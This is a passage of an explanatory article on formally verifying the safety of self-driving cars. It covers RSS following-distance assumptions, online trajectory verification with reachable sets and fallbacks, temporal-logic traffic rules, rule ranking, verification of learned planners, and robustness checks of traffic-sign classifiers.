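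The original theorem still holds because its proof assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, an assumption Hasuo marks as crucial in his version. A car that brakes harder than its assumed minimum is also safe, since it is always further back than the proof assumes. The theorem no longer applies when a developer enters realistic values for a particular truck into the formula so that the car can follow it more closely.

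Hills and bends change how hard a car can brake. The grip available for braking is the friction coefficient multiplied by the force pressing the car onto the road, and on a descent some of that grip is needed to counter gravity. On a dry 6 percent descent, the required gap grows only from 28 to 31 metres because both cars lose about the same amount of braking. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the same descent cuts the available braking from 0.1 g to 0.04 g. On a 10 percent descent, no braking is left, so a moving car can't stop and no gap behind a stopped car is long enough.

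In a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. At 25 m/s in a curve with a radius of 200 metres, a car with 0.7 g of grip has about 0.62 g left for braking. If the car ahead has already reached the straight, the required gap rises to 35 metres. This problem arises partly because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues map every curved lane onto a straight one to keep the RSS proofs manageable. The mapping preserves who is behind whom but omits the grip needed to turn, so a developer has to account for it by lowering b_r in bends.

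Koopman and colleagues' most extreme case is a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The front car slides down one side and up the other, then slides backwards into the car behind, which had left a large gap but could not stop on the ice either. RSS has a separate formula for cars moving towards each other, but its rule for following a car doesn't account for that car sliding back.

### Proving safety in small pieces

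Koopman and colleagues propose handling this variety by dividing the operational design domain into micro-ODDs, small sets of conditions that each have their own worst case. One could be a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another could be any hill with patches of ice. RSS gives a gap that is safe for everything in a given micro-ODD, and the car switches micro-ODDs as conditions change.

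Their example table gives a gap for each combination of the two cars' braking abilities. With the car behind on ice and the car ahead on a good surface, the gap exceeds half a kilometre. By the formula, a gap that long means the rear car can brake at no more than about 0.07 g. The car needs to keep such a gap only while that combination applies.

The scheme lets a developer focus on the most common driving conditions. These get narrow micro-ODDs with short gaps, while rare conditions share a broad micro-ODD that makes the car cautious. A company could launch a car that drove at under 20 km/h in most circumstances, then add faster micro-ODDs as it validated them. Engineers could also reproduce the worst case of each micro-ODD on a test track. Koopman and colleagues considered running the formula on probability distributions instead, but rejected this because the result would no longer be a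 proof.

The car can only partly determine from its sensors which micro-ODD it is in, so the authors would combine sensor data with prior expectations. Near freezing and after rain, the car should assume there is scattered ice even if it has detected none, and it should slow down before a bridge. If a ball rolls into the street, the car should expect a child. It might also brake from time to time to check how much grip it has. The authors leave the mathematics of switching between micro-ODDs to future work.

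They acknowledge that this may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it puts the uncertainty in a more usable form. That seems right, but picking the wrong micro-ODD can be very dangerous. Suppose the example car selects the dry-road micro-ODD when it is actually on ice, and follows at 28 metres, a gap based on braking at 0.7 g. The proof for that micro-ODD is still correct but does not apply on ice. If the front car makes an emergency stop on a patch of good road, then in the worst case the rear car hits it with a speed difference of about 21 m/s, or 77 km/h.

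So the choice of micro-ODD has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a car spends one hour in a million in a micro-ODD that is too optimistic, and the vehicle ahead makes an emergency stop once in a thousand hours. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a billion hours, which matches the target that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set for fatalities. But they are unlikely to be independent, because drivers brake suddenly when they meet fog or see somebody skid, which is also when a car is most likely to have misjudged the road. A developer would need data on the two events together, which are scarce because the events are rare.

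Micro-ODDs are most useful for conditions that change slowly and that the car can observe, such as the speed limit or the slope of a mapped road. Koopman and colleagues list both properties among their criteria for drawing micro-ODD boundaries. Friction affects the gap more than anything else, but it often changes quickly and the car often cannot observe it.

### How close to the limit a car should drive

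A car that follows provable rules can still drive assertively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted their rules to lead to "agile" driving. A precise limit lets the car use all the room up to it. Without one, a developer has to add a safety margin and has no good way to tell how large it should be.

The numbers partly support this. At 60 km/h, UN Regulation No. 157 requires a gap of about 27 metres, while RSS requires 17 with the dry-road example values. But the comparison depends on those values. If the developer counts on only 0.5 g of braking, RSS also requires 27 metres.

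Another argument for RSS comes from comparing it with the emergency braking systems in ordinary cars, which usually act when the time to collision (the gap divided by the difference in speed) falls to a second or two. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), in *Vision Zero*, give the example of a car travelling at 10 m/s behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s. A system that acts at 2 seconds would do nothing until the gap shrank to 2 centimetres. RSS accounts for the possibility that the front car brakes, so it requires a safe gap even when both cars travel at the same speed.

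But a precise limit can also tempt a developer to let the car drive too close to it. Planning software typically scores possible trajectories for progress and comfort, and rejects those that break a safety rule. If the rule allows 28 metres and a shorter gap means faster progress, the software will tend to settle at 28 metres. The car's safety then always depends on every assumption in the formula. If the front car brakes at 1.1 g instead of 0.9 g, the formula requires 35 metres, so a car that habitually leaves 50 still stops in time, but one that leaves 28 may not. Overestimating the gap by a metre also puts the car closer than the rule allows. Similarly, if a planner only has to avoid collisions for which the car would be to blame, nothing makes it slow down for the pedestrian at the red light.

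An obvious response is to score a trajectory lower as it nears the limit, so that the car normally keeps more room than the rule requires. This gives up some of the assertiveness that the precise limit was supposed to provide.

Human drivers do something like this when they ease off the accelerator before a situation becomes urgent. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, European Commission researchers compared RSS with three other driver models and criticised it because, as they modelled it, a driver either doesn't react or reacts fully. They found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of situations in which a crash is unavoidable, and that their own model, which includes anticipation, classified real traffic situations best. They had an interest in that result, but their criticism of the basic version of RSS is fair.

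*Vision Zero* offers a partial answer. It generalises the proof from constant braking to any agreed way of slowing down, then proposes one in which deceleration increases at a steady rate, known as jerk, until it reaches b_r. Braking that starts more gently requires a larger gap. For a car at 25 m/s that begins to brake at once, with b_r and b_f as before, the gap is 27 metres with a jerk of 5 m/s³ and 50 metres with a jerk of 2 m/s³. The paper aims to improve safety without reducing traffic flow, and whether the system would achieve that depends a good deal on how gentle the braking is.

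The authors designed this system to assist human drivers, who can switch it off. They estimate that it would prevent about 99 percent of front-to-rear crashes, based on their own judgement of what existing sensors could support. They also report, from crash records, that existing emergency braking and warning systems are associated with 64 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

### Who sets the numbers

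Every value in the formula except the two speeds is an assumption that someone has to choose. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS library, describes the values as "not yet defined and open for discussion/regulation". The library therefore ships with initial values that a developer can change. Two cars may comply with RSS and still keep very different distances, so a claim that a car follows RSS means little without the parameter values used.

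Manufacturers have a financial reason to want official values. Hasuo points out that they now face uncertain liability for crashes, and that a car that obeyed agreed rules would not be at fault. If a regulator set b_f at 0.9 g and a front car braked at 1.1 g, the manufacturer would not have had to prevent the resulting crash. A lower limit would therefore shift some of the risk from the manufacturer to other people on the road, as well as improving traffic flow.

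People promoted RSS during the drafting of some standards, among which Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846. This standard, published in 2022, specifies the kinds of assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake. It does not set values for these assumptions or require developers to use RSS. Its main benefit is that an assessor can ask a manufacturer for its assumptions and compare them with those of another manufacturer.

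Researchers still use RSS, often to evaluate other systems. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. Any network delay would add to the response time. With the example values, each extra tenth of a second adds nearly 4 metres to the gap.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts where other road users will go, infers the braking and acceleration limits in RSS from the recorded movements of nearby vehicles, so that it can allow for the weather, the type of vehicle and the style of driving. The aim is to make RSS less conservative, which is sensible for prediction. Using the inferred limits in a safety proof would be risky, because the theorem depends on how hard a car can brake, and past movements show only how hard its driver has braked so far. A driver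 who has never braked harder than 0.5 g may have a car that can brake at 0.9 g. Using the lower figure for the car ahead would cut the example gap from 28 metres to about 5, even with Koopman and colleagues' correction, and the car behind would hit it in the first real emergency stop.

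## Verifying planned trajectories against other road users and traffic rules

A following-distance rule covers two cars in one lane, but a car turning left at a busy junction has to deal with oncoming traffic, a cyclist and perhaps a pedestrian at once, so checking one gap is not enough to show that the turn is safe. RSS handles such cases by adding rules. Another approach, called online verification, lets the planning software propose any trajectory and checks each proposal just before the car drives it. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff explain that they check during the drive because all situations differ, and even after grouping similar ones, a developer would have an impractical number to verify in advance.

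When a planned trajectory is verified, the proof covers that one trajectory over the next few seconds, so it works with any planning software. Pek (2020) developed a detailed version of this approach at the Technical University of Munich in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* and tested it with BMW, which helped fund the research.

### Where everybody else could be

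The check relies on reachable sets. A road user's reachable set contains all the positions and speeds it could have at a given moment under stated limits. If X₀ contains every state the road user may be in now, allowing for sensor error, and U contains everything it can do by way of steering, braking and accelerating, then

R(t) = {states at time t that some start in X₀ and some inputs from U lead to}.

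Projecting R(t) onto the ground gives the area O(t) that the road user might occupy. A planned trajectory passes the check if the area under the automated car does not overlap any road user's O(t) at any time t. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) used this test in drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

Computing an exact reachable set for a vehicle takes too long, so the software computes a larger set that is certain to contain it. A trajectory that avoids the larger set also avoids the exact one, but the check rejects some trajectories that were safe.

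These sets grow quickly. Suppose a pedestrian stands at the kerb of a street 6 metres wide and may walk at 2 m/s in any direction. After t seconds they could be anywhere in a disc with a radius of 2t metres:

| Time | Radius of the disc | Street left free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 1 m | 5 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 4 m |
| 2 s | 4 m | 2 m |
| 3 s | 6 m | none |

Pek's test car, a BMW 7 Series, is 2.17 metres wide, so after 2 seconds it no longer fits through. Planners typically plan about ten seconds ahead, by which time the disc has a radius of 20 metres, so a car that had to avoid the whole disc for that long could hardly use a street with a pavement.

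### What lawful behaviour removes

The obvious way to shrink the sets is to assume that people obey the law. Pek took a list of such assumptions mainly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty on traffic rules. Each one leaves somebody out of the guarantee:

| Assumption about others | Who falls outside it |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody drives backwards in a lane | a driver reversing towards a parking space |
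| Drivers stop accelerating at the speed limit times a chosen speeding factor | anyone faster than that |
| Drivers change only into lanes with the same direction of travel | wrong-way drivers |
| Drivers keep a safe distance when they follow or merge | tailgaters and reckless cut-ins |
| Pedestrians walking along the road keep to a strip at its edge | jaywalkers |

Assuming limits on how road users move greatly shrinks the area they could occupy. With no other limits, a car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s² could be anywhere on a 72-metre stretch of road after 3 seconds. If it can't reverse and won't exceed 60 km/h, the stretch shrinks to about 38 metres. The change matters more for a pedestrian at the kerb. If they walk along the pavement and the software assumes they will keep to the edge, the disc of positions they could reach becomes a narrow strip, and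 the car can use the street again.

But the set does not cover a pedestrian who then steps into the road. When Pek's software detects a road user breaking an assumption, it drops that assumption for that road user, so the jaywalker's set expands as soon as the car detects the violation. By then the car may be too close to stop. Pek's guarantee is therefore similar to that of RSS, namely that if a collision occurs, someone else broke a rule.

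To account for hidden road users, Koschi and Althoff (2020) extended the prediction to "phantom" vehicles, which the software places wherever the car can't see, as though they were about to emerge. Their example is a left turn across oncoming traffic.

### Keeping a proven way to stop

Even lawful sets eventually cover the road if the software looks far enough ahead. Pek's solution is to prove only the beginning of the planned trajectory and attach an escape route to it. In each planning cycle:

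1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The checking software computes where every other road user could lawfully be.
3. It looks for the last moment on the proposed trajectory at which the car could still get to safety, and plans a fallback path from there. The fallback must end with the car either stationary in a place where it may stop or following another vehicle at a safe distance.
4. If it finds a fallback in time, the car may drive the first part of the proposal, and the new fallback goes into memory. If it doesn't, the car drives the fallback already in memory.

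As with RSS, the proof is by induction. The car starts parked, and its first fallback is to stay parked. In each later cycle, the car follows the newly proposed trajectory only if it comes with a proven fallback, and otherwise uses the previous fallback. That fallback is still safe because it avoided everything other road users could lawfully do, including what they have since done.

A fallback makes the pedestrian at the kerb much less of an obstacle. Suppose a stationary car counts as safe, since a pedestrian who walks into it has caused the contact. The car then needs to avoid the growing disc only until it has stopped. If g is the sideways clearance, w the walking speed, b the car's braking and ρ its response time, the car may pass at any speed up to

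v = b (g/w − ρ).

With braking of 6 m/s², a response time of 0.3 seconds and the car on the far side of the 6-metre street, g is about 3.8 metres and the maximum speed v is 9.6 m/s, or 35 km/h. With pedestrians on both kerbs and the car in the middle, the maximum falls to 14 km/h. Someone standing half a metre from the car's side could touch it within 0.25 seconds, which is less than the response time, so the car is not allowed to move at all. The car can therefore drive on some streets where pedestrians move freely, but not on crowded ones. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) reports the same difficulty for mobile robots, which perform worse in populated places when they use conservative models of obstacles. The paper proposes using the pedestrians' current velocity.

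Verification has to keep pace with the planner. Pek notes that earlier online methods were too slow for planners that replan 20 times a second or more, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds per cycle, and that many of them offered no alternative when they rejected a plan. In his recorded drives, prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and fallback planning took 16.1, though a crowded junction takes longer than an empty road. If verification finishes late, the car can still safely follow its previous fallback plan, but it may brake unnecessarily. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff address this by first computing a coarse, cautious answer and then refining it for as long as time allows.

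### What happened on the test track and in Munich

In August 2018 Pek carried out 127 test runs on a fenced BMW site near Munich at speeds of up to 54 km/h. For safety, the only real obstacles were foam dummies, and a computer simulated the moving vehicles and pedestrians. To show that the check works with any planner, Pek used a deliberately bad one that picked random speeds and swerved. In one run it accelerated towards a foam car without reacting to it, and after 7 seconds the fallback took over and stopped the BMW just short of the dummy. In other runs the fallback swerved around a pedestrian or into the next lane, with sideways acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s².

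For busier scenes, he recorded traffic in the Munich area and ran the software on the recordings. In a left turn at a junction, the check rejected the turn for about three seconds because an oncoming vehicle might have reached the car while the car waited for a cyclist to pass. The fallback was to stop before the junction. After the cyclist passed, the check approved the turn and the car went ahead of the oncoming traffic. In a lane change in dense traffic, the fallback was to swerve back into the original lane, but the car never needed it.

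In another recording, a man looking at his phone walks along the pavement and then crosses in front of the car. The car slows in time to let him cross, but only because Pek had removed the rule against crossing for this pedestrian. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make that decision. The car's safety around jaywalkers would then depend on how well the module spots them, and there is no proof of how well it would do so.

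Pek also replaced the planner with one that ignored all other road users. The car still got through the junction and past the pedestrian safely, though it braked at up to 6 m/s² and stopped for nearly 2 seconds at the junction. This is good evidence that the check doesn't depend on the planner, but weaker evidence about real traffic, because people in a recording can't react to what the car does.

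To find out how often the check would intervene, Pek recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometre route and treated the driver's current steering and acceleration, held constant for 6 seconds, as the planned trajectory. On the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.6 percent. He examined each failure by hand:

| Reason for the failure | Checks | Pek's verdict |
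| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| No right-of-way rules in the prediction | 33 | false alarm |
| Optimisation software found no solution | 14 | false alarm |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the mapped road | 7 | false alarm |

More than half the failures were therefore false alarms. Some of those labelled "justified" may not have been necessary either, since the check is right to reject a trajectory when the sensor data are poor, even though the road may have been clear. The longest unnecessary intervention would have slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h in 1.75 seconds because a car ahead turned into a parking area that wasn't on the map.

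Passengers might dislike this, so Pek also tested comfort with 31 people in a driving simulator. They rated an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, with and without the check. The version with the check scored at least as well on average in all five scenarios, and participants felt significantly safer in four. However, that version also received information about cars cutting in, which the ordinary one lacked, so some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from the fallbacks.

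### Writing a traffic rule in logic

Driving lawfully takes more than avoiding collisions, since a car can run a stop sign on an empty road. To check a trajectory against a traffic rule, a developer has to write the rule in a form a computer can evaluate, usually temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. □φ means that φ holds at every moment, ◇φ that it holds at some moment, and φ 𝒰 ψ that φ holds until ψ does.

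Take the rule "stop at a stop sign before entering the junction". A first attempt might be

□(near_sign → (¬in_junction 𝒰 stopped)).

At every moment, if the car is near the sign, it stays out of the junction until it has stopped. This looks right, but a car that obeyed it would never get past the sign. When the car has stopped and starts to roll forward, it is still near the sign and no longer stationary, so the formula requires it to stop again. The condition has to apply once, on arrival:

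□(arrives_at_sign → (¬in_junction 𝒰 stopped)).

This formula can still give the wrong result for a short trajectory. In the usual definition, "until" requires the car to stop before the trajectory ends, so a five-second plan that ends with the car still rolling towards the line breaks the rule. The developer has to add that never entering the junction is also acceptable, and specify how slow counts as stopped and how close to the line the car must be. A proof would not have caught the mistake in the first version, because it only checks whether the car satisfies the formula.

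Some rules are harder to check because their conditions have no agreed definition. A law may forbid drivers to hold up traffic "unreasonably". A developer could define this as driving 20 km/h below the limit for more than ten seconds, but that would forbid waiting behind a horse and allow a driver to block a lane for nine seconds to read a message. Courts decide such cases afterwards, based on the circumstances. Even "safe distance" can be defined in more than one way. In his simulator study, Pek read German law as requiring a gap of about two seconds, while his fallbacks use a distance calculated from braking.

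The rule for obeying a police officer's stop signal is easy to write as a formula: □(officer_signals_stop → stays_behind_line). But logic doesn't help the car work out whether officer_signals_stop is true, which means recognising that this person is an officer, that the raised hand is a signal, and that it is meant for this car.

Software can also use temporal logic to find a plan. It runs a model checker, a program that searches every possible course of events in a model, to try to prove that no acceptable path exists. If the proof fails, the counterexample is an acceptable path. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (Chandler, Porr and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation in which a car planned overtaking manoeuvres this way. The search took around 20 milliseconds, but preparing the model and passing messages brought the delay to about 3 seconds,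 during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres. Chandler and colleagues removed most of that delay by building a small checker into a robot's own code. Their robot plans around obstacles assuming that nothing else moves, which would be a poor assumption on a road.

### Checking whole scenes before the drive

Logic for driving also needs a way to talk about place. Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, add operators for the positions in front of, behind, left and right of a vehicle, along with names for individual vehicles. With SV for the automated car and POV for another car, the formula

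□ @SV ¬Front POV

means that, seen from SV, the other car is never in the space directly ahead. The operator @SV moves the point of view to wherever SV is at that moment.

To make checking easier, Tulcan and colleagues divide the road into a grid, with examples as small as five rows by three columns, and represent a car's position only by the cell it occupies. That is enough to work out the order of moves in an overtaking manoeuvre, but a formula about neighbouring cells can't express that a distance of 28 metres is safe on a dry road and deadly on ice. They recommend the method for work done in advance, such as generating test cases, and would leave exact positions to later planning stages.

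*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) keeps vehicle positions continuous and verifies scenes with several vehicles. A developer writes each vehicle's decision logic in Python, and the tool computes reachable sets for all the vehicles together. This is difficult because there are so many combinations of modes. In the paper's two-lane example, each car has three possible intentions and four possible tracks, making 12 modes. Seven such cars would have 12⁷, or about 36 million, joint modes, although the map rules out many. Verse explores only those that can arise from the starting situation. It verified one scene with seven vehicles and 37 modes in 90 seconds on a laptop. On scenes with many vehicles, it was about ten times faster than another tool, JuliaReach, but its reachable sets were looser, so it would be more likely to reject a safe scene.

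A check that takes ninety seconds is too slow to use in a moving car, though it is fine in an office. The two kinds of check also make different assumptions about other drivers. Pek's prediction allows them to do anything lawful, while Verse models them with decision logic that somebody wrote. If a real driver decides differently, Verse's result doesn't apply.

### Ranking rules that conflict

A delivery van is double-parked in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle. A self-driving car can pass only by crossing the line, which is illegal. If the car is programmed never to break a traffic rule, it will wait until the van's driver comes back.

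In 2019, Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks to handle such cases. Each rule scores every candidate trajectory by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance, and the developer ranks the rules. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked one. The developer may leave two rules unranked relative to each other, in which case some trajectories can't be compared.

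Behind the van, the car might have these choices:

| Trajectory | Collision risk | Distance over the line | Time blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | none | 0 m | until the van leaves |
| Pass when the other lane is clear | none | 30 m | short |
| Pass now, with a car approaching | high | 30 m | none |

Collision risk ranks highest, so the car never chooses the last option. If the solid line ranks above delay, the car waits behind the van indefinitely, because in a strict ranking one centimetre over the line outweighs any delay. If delay ranks above the line, the car passes the van, but it also crosses solid lines to save a few seconds behind a cyclist. A better solution is to split the delay rule in two, with "Do not stay behind a parked obstacle for more than 30 seconds" above the line rule and "save time" below it.

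Ranking the rules resolves the conflict between them, but the car must now recognize that the van is parked. The last vehicle in a queue at a red light may also have been stationary for 30 seconds, and a car that mistook it for a parked one would pull out and drive past the queue on the wrong side of the road. The ranking still makes the car easier to check, because the exception is written down, an investigator can see which rule took priority, and a developer can prove that the car never accepts a higher risk of collision to save time.

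The car still has to verify the pass itself. Suppose it needs 6 seconds to cover 30 metres in the other lane. An oncoming driver could be doing 60 km/h and would cover 100 metres in that time, so the car must see at least 130 metres of clear road before it pulls out. If a bend or the van hides part of that stretch, the software has to assume a vehicle is just out of sight, and the car can't go. An oncoming automated car that used Pek's assumptions would have ruled out anybody coming towards it in its own lane, so its guarantee would not cover the first car's sensible exception.

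### Planners that are neural networks

Pek's check treats the planner as a black box, so it works with any planner and could supervise a learned one. In his simulations, a learned driving agent that had caused collisions in 90 percent of runs caused none once the check restricted it. But the check has to run all the time, and a developer might prefer to prove properties of the learned planner itself.

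The usual tools for verifying neural networks rely on bound propagation, which computes limits that a network's output cannot exceed for a given set of inputs. These tools cannot handle large networks. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, put the practical limit at a few hundred neurons. Generative motion planners, which learn from example trajectories to produce varied new ones, often have millions of parameters.

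A comparison of networks of different sizes shows why bigger networks are harder to certify. Larger networks followed the example trajectories more closely, and the set of places the robot could actually reach shrank. But the set computed by the verification tools grew, because their bounds are loose and get looser as the network gets bigger. For one planner with 756 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the actual trajectories stayed close together.

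Nath and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the planner unverified. They train a single small network, with as few as two layers of eight neurons, to keep the robot on whatever trajectory it is given. Then they compute the robot's reachable set as it follows a trajectory from the planner, using bound propagation, which can handle a network this small. If the reachable set stays clear of obstacles, they add the trajectory to a library. While the robot operates, the planner proposes a trajectory and the robot follows the nearest one in the library.

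In a simulated quadcopter task, 78.5 percent of a planner's trajectories were safe when flown directly, and 94.4 percent were safe when the small network steered. With the library, the proof covered every starting position in the chosen set, because all trajectories that the tool couldn't certify were discarded.

The proofs are slow. Verifying 10 seconds of movement took 101 seconds for a ground robot, and verifying 5 seconds of flight took 36 minutes for a three-dimensional quadcopter model. Checking precomputed reachable sets against a new arrangement of obstacles took only 0.12 seconds, so a vehicle could do that step while moving. However, Nath and colleagues tested ground robots and quadcopters rather than cars, and used only stationary obstacles.

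A library can also miss manoeuvres that the planner rarely proposes, and these may well be the ones that matter, such as mounting the kerb to let an ambulance through. Nath and colleagues show that if the planner has a probability p of producing something close to a given manoeuvre, the developer needs about ln(1/α)/p samples to include it with probability 1 − α. For a manoeuvre that appears once in a hundred proposals, 95 percent confidence requires about 300 samples. At 101 seconds each, they take over eight hours to compute on one machine, for one kind of situation. The theorem assumes that the robot's movement has no random disturbances and that the tool can certify the manoeuvre.

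### Which manoeuvres the checks hold back

The best evidence comes from Pek's 101 failed checks, which point to three kinds of driving. Of these failures, 33 came from turning or continuing across the path of someone who ought to give way, 26 from close following, and three from the pedestrian who suddenly entered the lane. The human driver went round the pedestrian by moving slightly into the oncoming lane, while the software searched for a way to stop within its own lane and found none.

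Only some of these limitations come from requiring a proof. Pek left out right-of-way rules because they depend on what each driver, including the automated car, intends to do, and he expects to add them. The 14 solver failures look like an ordinary software fault. The car that turned into the parking area is a better example of a limitation caused by requiring a proof. A statistical predictor would have predicted that it was going to park. A method that has to cover every possibility had no lane to confine the car to, so its prediction included the car going anywhere, even back into the BMW's path.

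The close following is harder to classify. The driver broke the safe-distance rule 26 times without hitting anything, as drivers often do. Other drivers would cut in more often ahead of a car that kept the rule. Whether the rule would block a reasonable manoeuvre or prevent a bad habit depends on how likely the car in front is to brake hard, which the check leaves out by design.

In Pek's recordings, the car completed both the lane change and the left turn, waiting briefly before the turn. He concludes that the method doesn't make a car overly conservative, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a human driving one route in one city. The study also counted only the times the method rejected what the driver did, so it couldn't show how long an automated car would have waited at each junction, or how often it would have passed up a gap that the driver took.

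## Verifying the recognition of road signs

The temporal-logic formula for a stop sign is useful only if the car recognizes that it has reached one. Cars usually do this from a camera image in two steps. A detector finds the sign and draws a box around it, and then a classifier identifies the kind of sign in the box. Most proofs about signs concern only the classifier and assume that the detector drew the box correctly.

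Nobody can describe mathematically what every stop sign looks like, so researchers instead prove that the classifier's answer stays the same when the image changes slightly.

### How much is "a little"

To a computer, an image is a list of brightness values from 0 to 255, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, apply the standard definition of the property to sign classifiers. If x is the image, F(x) is the classifier's answer and ε is the largest permitted change to any one value, then the classifier is locally robust at x if

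F(x′) = F(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

The smallest images in the study measure 30 by 30 pixels and contain 2,700 values, three per pixel. With ε = 10, a value of 24 in one test image may become anything from 14 to 34, and the other 2,699 values may also change by up to 10, in any combination. Even counting only whole numbers, that allows roughly 10³⁵⁷⁰ images, far too many to test one by one.

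This set suits solvers because each value has its own range, independent of the rest. If a neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, the sum can change by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, a neuron that subtracts a neighbouring value of 20 from a value of 24 gives 4. With ε = 1 the result stays between 2 and 6, and with ε = 3 it stays between −2 and 10. Bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has limits on the score for each class of sign. If the original class always scores above the others, the tool has proved that the answer stays the same for every permitted image. If the tool instead finds a permitted image for which another class scores at least as high, that image is a counterexample.

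Robustness does not require the classifier's answer to be right. A classifier that labelled every image "keep right" would be robust at every distance, so a robustness figure means little without an accuracy figure.

The size of ε is also limited, however good the solver. Suppose two photographs taken at dusk are framed identically, but one shows a 30 km/h sign and the other an 80 km/h sign. If the digits have a brightness of 40 and the background 65, the photographs differ by at most 25 at any pixel, so their average lies within 12.5 of both. A classifier that classified both photographs correctly and was robust at ε = 15 would have to classify the average image as both 30 km/h and 80 km/h, which is impossible.

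### Forty-five cases and no proof

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is a widely used set of photographs of signs in 43 classes. Postovan and Erașcu trained three networks on it and submitted them to the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Research teams have run their tools on shared problems in this competition every year since 2020.

| Input size | Parameters | Accuracy on German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
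| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 1,775,264 | 96.5% | 88.2% | 81.5% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 905,120 | 95.3% | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| 30 × 30 pixels | 1,005,584 | 81.5% | not given | not given |

These are binarised networks, in which most weights are either +1 or −1. Postovan and Erașcu chose them mainly to suit devices with little computing power, and kept them small partly to make verification easier. For each of the three networks, they picked three photographs at random and set ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, which makes 45 cases in total. A tool has eight minutes for each case.

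*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool in the latest round, α,β-CROWN, solved 36 of the 45 cases (80 percent), all by finding a counterexample. No tool proved any case robust. α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples in 43 cases in 2025 (Kaulen and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and in all 45 in 2024 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The falling count does not show that the tool got worse, because the organisers have changed how they check counterexamples and the photographs may differ from year to year.

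The tools mostly worked, and they showed that the networks are not robust. Some cases at ε = 15 may have been impossible to pass, if the photographs were as dim as those of the two speed limit signs at dusk. That explanation hardly applies at ε = 1, a change no person would notice, yet the nine cases at that distance in 2024 also had counterexamples.

A counterexample does not show how often a car would make the mistake. Camera noise often changes pixel values by more than one level, but random noise is very unlikely to produce the particular combination of changes that a solver finds by searching. The solver may also use fractional values such as 24.3, which a camera that records whole numbers cannot produce.

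Binarised networks are also difficult for solvers. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours adds up 27 inputs. If every weight is +1 or −1, the sum can change by up to 27 at ε = 1 and by up to 405 at ε = 15. A binarised neuron passes on only the sign of its sum, so the solver must consider both signs whenever the sum might cross zero. Twenty undecided neurons give about a million combinations. The number of parameters matters less than one might expect. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those cases allowed only one pixel to change.

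The tools also make mistakes. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, though α,β-CROWN did so only once in more than 3,000 answers. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

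### What certified training costs

A developer can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training rewards the network for naming each picture correctly. Certified training also uses bound propagation to calculate the worst scores the network could give within a chosen distance of the picture, and rewards the network when those scores still give the correct name. This makes the network's scores easier to bound and less sensitive to small changes in the picture, but it also makes the network less able to use fine detail.

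The 2026 competition included six networks trained this way on general photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, such as cats and lorries, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that the answer is stable.

| Pictures | ε, in brightness levels | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
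| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Conventionally trained networks commonly exceed 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Certified training at a distance of 2 therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by several points, and increasing the distance to 8 lowers it by another 26. A car that misread over 40 percent of clean signs would be useless, even if its answers were very stable.

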